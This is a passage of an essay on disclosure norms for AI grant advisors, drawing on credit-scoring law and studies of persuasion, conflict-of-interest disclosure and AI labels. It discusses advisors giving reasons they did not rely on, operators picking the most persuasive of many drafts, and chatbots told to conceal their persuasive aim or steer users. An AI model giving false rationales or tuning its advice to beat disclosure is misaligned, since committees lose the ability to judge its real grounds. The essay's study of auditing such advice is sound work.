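Lenders already deal with a version of this problem. When a lender turns someone down based on a credit score, Regulation B makes the lender responsible for working out the reasons from the scoring system. An accuracy norm for AI advice could likewise place the duty on the operator, who can run tests even if the model cannot inspect its own workings. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of responsibility in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that ComplexDiscovery cites, when it declined to treat the airline's chatbot as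 a separate legal entity.

The operator could attach the results to the advice: "The advisor recommended this project in 45 of 50 runs. When we removed the past grants, it recommended the project in 15. Replacing the new method with an established one made no measurable difference." A committee member needs no technical knowledge to understand this, and the three who object to past grants would know what to discuss.

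Such statements are harder to produce for a language model than for a credit score. In a simple scoring system, each factor contributes a known number of points, so the lender can read the reasons from the points. For a language model, testing 20 features of one application with three replacements per feature, at 50 runs per replacement, takes 3,000 runs. Testing every pair of features with a single replacement, at 50 runs per pair, takes another 9,500. This may be practical for the few applications near the funding line, but hardly for thousands of them. With so many tests, some features will appear to matter by chance, so the operator should repeat any surprising result before reporting it.

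### Offering a case without calling it the cause

If nobody has run the tests, the operator could change the wording. The advice might read: "The advisor recommends this project. Here is a case for funding it. Nobody has tested whether these considerations led to the recommendation." This presents the new method as an argument for funding the project, not as the advisor's reason for recommending it, so it satisfies the norm's ban on borrowed reasons. The model can write this without knowing anything about itself.

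This solution gives up the other half of the norm, since the committee still doesn't learn about the past grants. A committee that wanted a second opinion gets an argument for one side instead. Members can still judge whether novelty is a good reason to fund research, but they can no longer treat the advisor's mention of it as evidence of how the advisor assessed the project.

A disclaimer that the stated reasons are untested may be acceptable for a minor grant, and it is better than a confident explanation that nobody has checked. But if the operator could easily run the tests and chooses the disclaimer because the results might be awkward, the operator is avoiding the duty to state the real reasons. It should have to explain why the reasons remain untested, just as a lender cannot satisfy Regulation B by saying that its scoring system is too complicated to explain.

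### Checking reasons across many cases

A single rationale may be impossible to disprove, but an advisor that gives hundreds of them may contradict itself. If it praises new methods in the projects it recommends but rejects other projects with equally new methods, an auditor might conclude that novelty was not the real reason. The auditor can make this comparison without the model's cooperation or access to it.

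In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims tested how well an imagined organisation could defend its decisions, whatever they were. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, including their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend, and set aside 1,235 cases for the organisation to defend. For each person in those cases, it searched the remaining records for a small group with matching features, such as the same type of charge and number of earlier convictions, that had reoffended significantly more or less often than people overall. It could then truthfully say that people like this one were high or low risk.

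Four systems made the decisions. One used the original COMPAS predictions, another sorted people by race, a third used perfect information about who would reoffend, and the last chose at random. The justifications could mention up to three features but never race, age or sex.

With the original predictions, the organisation could defend more than 90% of its decisions. In more than 68% of cases, it could have defended either decision, high risk or low, with a statistically significant fact. The searches succeeded so often partly because the organisation tried many groups and reported only the one that suited it, which someone who saw only her own case could not notice.

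Zhou and Joachims then gave an imaginary auditor all the decisions and justifications at once. One of their measures, sufficiency, is the share of people fitting each stated justification who received the same decision. The last column of the table gives the result when the justifications could also mention race.

| How the decisions were made | Decisions with a usable justification | Sufficiency, race excluded | Sufficiency, race allowed |
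|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS predictions | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| By race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| With perfect knowledge | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| At random | 83% | 50% | 50% |

The racist system was hard to detect from its stated justifications alone. Their sufficiency was 62%, but even the system with perfect knowledge reached only 67%, because short reasons always have exceptions. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold separating dishonest justifications from honest but simplified ones. For example, an advisor can sincerely prefer new methods and still reject some because they cost too much.

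The jump from 62% to 92% is much more revealing. When the auditor proposed race as a reason, it explained the racist system's decisions far better than the official reasons did, while the results for the other systems hardly changed. Zhou and Joachims point out that this comparison does not use the official explanations. An auditor needs only the cases, the decisions and a suspicion about what is really driving them.

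A funder could do the same with a year of recommendations. Suppose the advisor recommended 12 of the 30 applications with outstandingly new methods, and 16 of the 20 from people with past grants. The sufficiency of novelty would be 40%, and the sufficiency of past grants would be 80%. Instead of waiting a year, the funder could run the advisor on old applications before letting it advise anyone.

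The figures would still not prove that the advisor based its decisions on past grants. Experienced applicants may write better proposals, and the advisor may have responded to the writing. An operator could also reward an advisor for avoiding contradictions, which would teach it to choose reasons that rarely conflict with its other decisions. The imagined organisation in the Florida study deliberately chose its reasons this way. In the version where it stayed silent when it had no supporting justification, it never gave the same reason for opposite decisions, even when defending the racist system.

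Patterns across cases are therefore more useful for suggesting a hidden reason than for proving it. Once the funder has noticed the 16 out of 20, it no longer has to test every feature of every application. It can remove the past grants from those 16 and run the advisor again.

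## Disclosing that reasons were selected to persuade

An advisor can state its main reasons correctly and still mislead a committee about how its advice was selected. Suppose every statement in the advice is true, and reruns confirm that the main reason was the one it gave, "Mainly because she has won grants before". The committee would probably still want to know that the operator threw away 40 drafts that gave the same reason but also warned that the budget looked too high.

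A disclosure norm could require four kinds of information about that process.

| Disclosure | What a member can do with it | Who can supply it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim: what somebody trained, prompted or selected the rationale to achieve | Read the text as advocacy and look for what it omits | The developer for training, the body deploying the advisor for prompts and selection | Inspect the instructions, the training reward and the scoring code |
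| Selection: how many drafts there were, how the operator chose between them, and what the discarded ones said | See how typical the chosen reasons are | The body deploying the advisor | Compare its logs with the developer's usage records, and sample new drafts |
| Audience: whether members received different rationales | Compare texts before voting | The body deploying the advisor | Put all the texts side by side |
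| Opposition: the strongest considerations against the recommendation | Weigh them, or put them to the applicant | The model can draft them, but someone with no stake in the result should choose | Ask an independent reviewer for the best objection and see whether the advice includes it |

The model is a poor source for most of this information. It normally has no record of the reward used to train it, and it can't determine how many other drafts the operator sampled or what a colleague read in another conversation. As with principal grounds, the duty to disclose has to fall on the people who built and ran the model.

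Developers train most chat models partly on human approval, so a general statement that the advice is meant to win approval could be true of almost any advice, and committee members would soon skip it. Members would learn more from being told whether anyone prompted the model, or scored its drafts, to win the agreement of their particular committee.

Disclosing the discarded drafts can reveal more than disclosing the aim to persuade. If 61 of 64 drafts cited the past grants and the committee received one of the three about novelty, a member can see that her text is unusual. This is only a clue about the advisor's grounds, since a model can mention a consideration in most drafts without relying on it. Heavy preference training can remove the past grants from every draft, and then only the developer's account of the training would help. An operator could also hide drafts by sampling them off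 the record, which is a good reason to compare its logs with the developer's count of requests.

Instead of disclosing that members received different rationales, the deploying body could send everyone the same one. This would block schemes that depend on private messages, but a key member could still be targeted by getting the common text a week early or a longer briefing. Another drawback is that a statistician and a patient representative may need different explanations of the same trial. A workable compromise is to let members ask the advisor questions privately and then circulate the questions and answers to everyone before the vote.

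The requirement to disclose opposing reasons is the easiest to satisfy in form only, because an operator can always offer a weak objection, such as that the project might take longer than planned. One check is to show trial readers the rationale with and without the objection. If including the objection doesn't reduce agreement at all, it probably isn't the strongest one available.

### When admitting a conflict of interest makes advice worse

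Virtually all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the study's design in full.

The experiment divided 147 students into advisors and estimators. An estimator saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Before guessing, she read a suggestion from an advisor who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisors had this conflict of interest saw a note disclosing it in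 large type beneath the suggestion. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Advisor gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

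Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors also gave private estimates, which they were paid to make accurate and which therefore indicate what they believed. Their suggestions exceeded these estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Suggestions rose by $4.00, while the gap between them and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could be due to chance.

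With disclosure, individual guesses were further from the truth than before, even though one row of the table shows an average guess of $18.14, almost equal to the average true value. The average came close by luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars even when advisors had no reason to inflate their estimates, and the inflated advice partly corrected that mistake.

Cain and colleagues addressed this weakness in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors wrote out the disclosure by hand. This time, estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. Disclosure still affected both sides' earnings much as before.

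*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two explanations for why advisors might exaggerate more after a disclosure. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors expect the audience to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisors feel free to exaggerate because the audience has been warned. An AI advisor may not feel this freedom, but the person who selects its drafts might, and could easily use the disclosure as an excuse.

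Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three later experiments with results more favourable to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when audiences got feedback and advisors could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when audiences could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisors worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to recognise. Many of Koch and Schmidt's advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value and gave figures outside it, so feedback showed that they had lied. But a doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company can sincerely believe that the company's drug is best, and no feedback will prove otherwise.

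An operator's selection is easier to expose than a doctor's bias, because logs can show whether somebody sampled 64 drafts and kept the one with the highest predicted agreement, while whether a method is outstandingly new is a matter of opinion. If the logs survive, a funder can punish an operator who conceals the selection. Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked under a similar condition.

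Cain and Banker also describe a "burden of disclosure". People who learn of an advisor's conflict of interest trust the advice less but may feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can refuse without the advisor seeing. Few committee members would worry about offending a model, but they may not want to insult the secretary who chose the draft and is in the room. A secret ballot would help by letting them reject the draft privately.

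### Telling people that it is AI, and telling them what it is for

The most common disclosure about AI text is that AI wrote it, and this seems to have very little effect on how persuasive the text is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

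Other studies find that people rate messages lower when told an AI wrote them, but the label often affects their stated opinions more than their behaviour. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews other studies where disclosure changed people's evaluations of AI content more readily than their behaviour. Committee members who say they distrust AI advice may therefore still follow it.

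Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure of the chatbot's aim, which matters more here. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the large British experiment on political persuasion. The prompt also told it not to reveal its goal. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same card plus a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, and the instructions themselves, including the order to conceal the goal.

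| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no effect because almost all participants, between 98% and 99% in every group, already knew they had talked to a chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect, and the estimated reduction appeared for all 60 policies. Participants who saw this disclosure argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier.

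This is encouraging for a norm that requires operators to state their aim, but the experiment's design limits what a committee can conclude from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the additions together, so the order to conceal the goal may have caused much of the effect, and an operator who admits to choosing a persuasive draft will usually have no such order to reveal. Political positions also have no agreed correct answers, so nobody knows whether the warned participants became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just harder to persuade. If they were just harder to persuade, a similar warning could halve the appeal of a strong project as well as a weak one.

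The chatbot also could not adapt to the disclosure, because its server never learned which group a participant was in. An optimized advisor could adapt if its operator scored drafts by how readers reacted to the rationale and the disclosures together, since the highest-scoring draft would be the one that best overcame their suspicion. The advisor could then exaggerate as the coin advisors did, without anybody feeling licensed to exaggerate. The Old Bailey prosecutors also invented more evidence for a stubborn juror. To prevent this, a funder could require operators to finalize the rationale before they attach the disclosures.

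A shopping experiment gave a less hopeful result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue with a chatbot's help. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to promote these books, 61.2% of participants chose one. When participants were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" labels beside them, 55.5% did. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, a true drop of 10 points would also fit the data.

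The warning in the shop was vaguer than the card in the political experiment, and shoppers had little reason to resist, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. But the chatbots' tactics suggest a more basic problem. The tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't supply what the chatbot left out about the others. Likewise, members in a funding round could discount the praise for one project and still have only two dull sentences about each of the others. Disclosure of opposing considerations should therefore include the case for the best alternative, preferably written by someone other than the advisor.

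Some evidence suggests that such contrasts help. Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that putting biased advice directly beside unbiased advice was one way to correct people's failure to discount the biased advice enough. Robertson found in *Biased Advice* that a disclosure mandate improved laypeople's performance when they also had access to unbiased advisors.

Warnings without such help can fail even when they are explicit. In a test that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who was trying to make them answer too high or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, whether high or low, and the warnings had no significant effect. An advisor's estimate that a project will help 40,000 people could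 influence a group's judgment in the same way, even if the operator clearly admits choosing it for its appeal.

### What a general disclaimer adds

Many chatbots constantly display a reminder that they make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar reminder with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design, and answered again. Some participants saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem.

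The researchers compared how often people followed good advice with how often they followed bad advice. The disclaimer significantly improved this ratio on the logic questions but not on the bean jars, and it did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. The difference may be because readers can recheck a logical argument but can't verify a count of half-hidden beans. Judgements about a project's promise are often similarly hard to verify.

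Bo and colleagues also expect static warnings to lose their effect as people get used to them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the same doubt about disclosing intent. Both experiments measured first encounters. A member who sees an identical notice on forty applications may have stopped reading it by the tenth, so the notice should include something specific to the application whenever possible.

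### Giving the committee less to read

The advisor could omit persuasive reasons and supply only evidence, such as a list of facts from the application with page references. Members would then weigh the facts themselves, without having to trust a claim about why the advisor reached its view. Whoever picks the facts can still favour one side, so the selection would also need to be disclosed.

The closest test is a third condition in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave its reasoning but left readers to work out the final answer. People resisted bad advice better on both tasks, but they took significantly longer, and on the bean jars they ignored more good advice by one measure. A committee short of time might use this option only for its closest decisions.

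The advisor could instead recommend funding without giving a rationale, so that it can't present a reason it didn't rely on. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues and the one at MIT Solve give this option some support, since rationales made people follow the advice more without improving their decisions. But the three members who object to using past grants as a criterion would be no better off than with a false rationale, because they still wouldn't learn that the advisor had used it.

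*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for hiding reasons. In its model, a person makes a first decision, sees an AI's recommendation, and may change her mind. If the two disagree, the AI may have used a fact she missed (an attention difference), or both may have used the same facts but weighed them differently (a comprehension difference). An interpretable AI shows her which it is, while an uninterpretable one gives only its recommendation.

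Invented figures show how this works. A member has decided against a project that the advisor recommends. If the advisor noticed something she overlooked, the chance that the project deserves funding is 90%. If it only weighs the same facts differently, the chance is 30%. Both causes are equally likely. When she can't see the reasons, her estimate is the average:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

This is above one half, so she follows the advisor every time they disagree, and she is right 60% of the time. If she could see the reasons, she would follow it only when it had noticed something new. She would be right in 90% of those cases and in 70% of the others, or 80% overall. Hiding the reasons makes the advisor twice as persuasive and the member less accurate. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, someone who only wants to be right can't gain from having the reasons withheld. She may lose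 even when she and the advisor agree, because she might have learned a fact from its reasons that would have changed her mind.

The result can reverse if members care about looking competent. Suppose some members are excellent at weighing evidence and others are worse at it than the AI. When the reasons are visible and members disagree with the AI only about how to weigh them, the excellent members rightly keep to their own view. The others would do better to follow the AI, but they refuse too because following it would reveal their weakness. When the reasons are hidden, even an excellent member may think she has overlooked something and follow the advice. The weaker members can then follow it without looking incompetent and benefit from the AI's better judgement. But the excellent members now make some mistakes they would have avoided, so overall accuracy improves only if excellent members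 are rare enough.

Members of a committee do change their minds in front of colleagues, so the concern about reputation is realistic. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of nondisclosure may disappear when someone later verifies the decisions or when members have to document them, as grants committees commonly do. Their AI also reports its honest judgement, and nobody has tuned it to win agreement. An operator with a favourite project would gain the same extra persuasiveness from nondisclosure, and the committee would lose its best means of noticing the favouritism.

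Two of their other suggestions fit a committee better. One is to let people consult the AI in private, so that they can change their minds without an audience. The other is for the AI to raise "flags" that point to overlooked facts instead of arguing for a rival interpretation. An advisor might write "page 7 reports a second pilot study" and let the members decide how much it matters. Persuasion is most justified in cases like this, because members can check the claim themselves.

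### The grants advice with its disclosures attached

Written out with all four disclosures, the original advice about the new method might read:

"This project should be funded because its method is new. The grants office chose this wording from 64 drafts because it expected the committee to accept it. Of those drafts, 61 cited the applicant's past grants instead. Every committee member has received only this text. The strongest objection to funding the project is that no other laboratory has reproduced the pilot results."

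The table adds one disclosure at a time. Two of the five members value past grants, and three object to using them as a criterion. The chances that they agree are invented, and the last column assumes that they vote independently.

| Text added | Words | What changes for a member | Agreement: two who value past grants | Agreement: three who object | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
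| Recommendation and reason | 7 | She believes that novelty led to the advice | 80% | 70% | 89% |
| Aim | 14 | She suspects that the reason is there for its appeal | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Selection | 14 | She learns that past grants probably mattered more | 80% | 30% | 49% |
| Audience | 9 | She knows that her colleagues read the same reason | 80% | 30% | 49% |
| Opposition | 13 | She has a specific weakness to look into | 70% | 20% | 28% |

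The statement of aim makes everybody more suspicious without giving them anything specific to suspect, so it loses votes even among the two members who would have been content with the real reason. The sentence about the drafts regains those two votes but loses the other three, because those members now have the fact they would have wanted to debate. An operator who cared only about acceptance would most want to leave that sentence out. The sentence about the audience loses no votes here, though it would be awkward for an operator who had written five different letters.

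If the project deserves the money, the disclosures have done harm by making the committee more likely to turn it down. Members may also blame the wrong party. In the British experiment, disclosing the chatbot's instructions made people judge the campaign behind it more harshly and support stronger penalties against it. The text names the grants office because the applicant had no part in choosing the draft.

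The disclosures add only 50 words to each application, or 2,000 words over forty applications, which is about eight minutes of reading. The statements of aim and audience could go on a cover page if they are the same for every application. That would leave 27 words on each application, all about that project, and members would be less likely to start skipping the disclosures.

The grants office could also stop selecting among drafts. A single draft would have about a 95% chance of citing the past grants, and the advice could then read: "Fund this project. The applicant has won grants like this before. This is the advisor's first and only draft." That is 19 words, compared with 35 for the selected reason with its aim and drafts disclosed. If members reacted to the past grants as they do in the table, the chance of a majority would be the same 49%. The office should still tell the committee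 about the objection concerning the pilot results.
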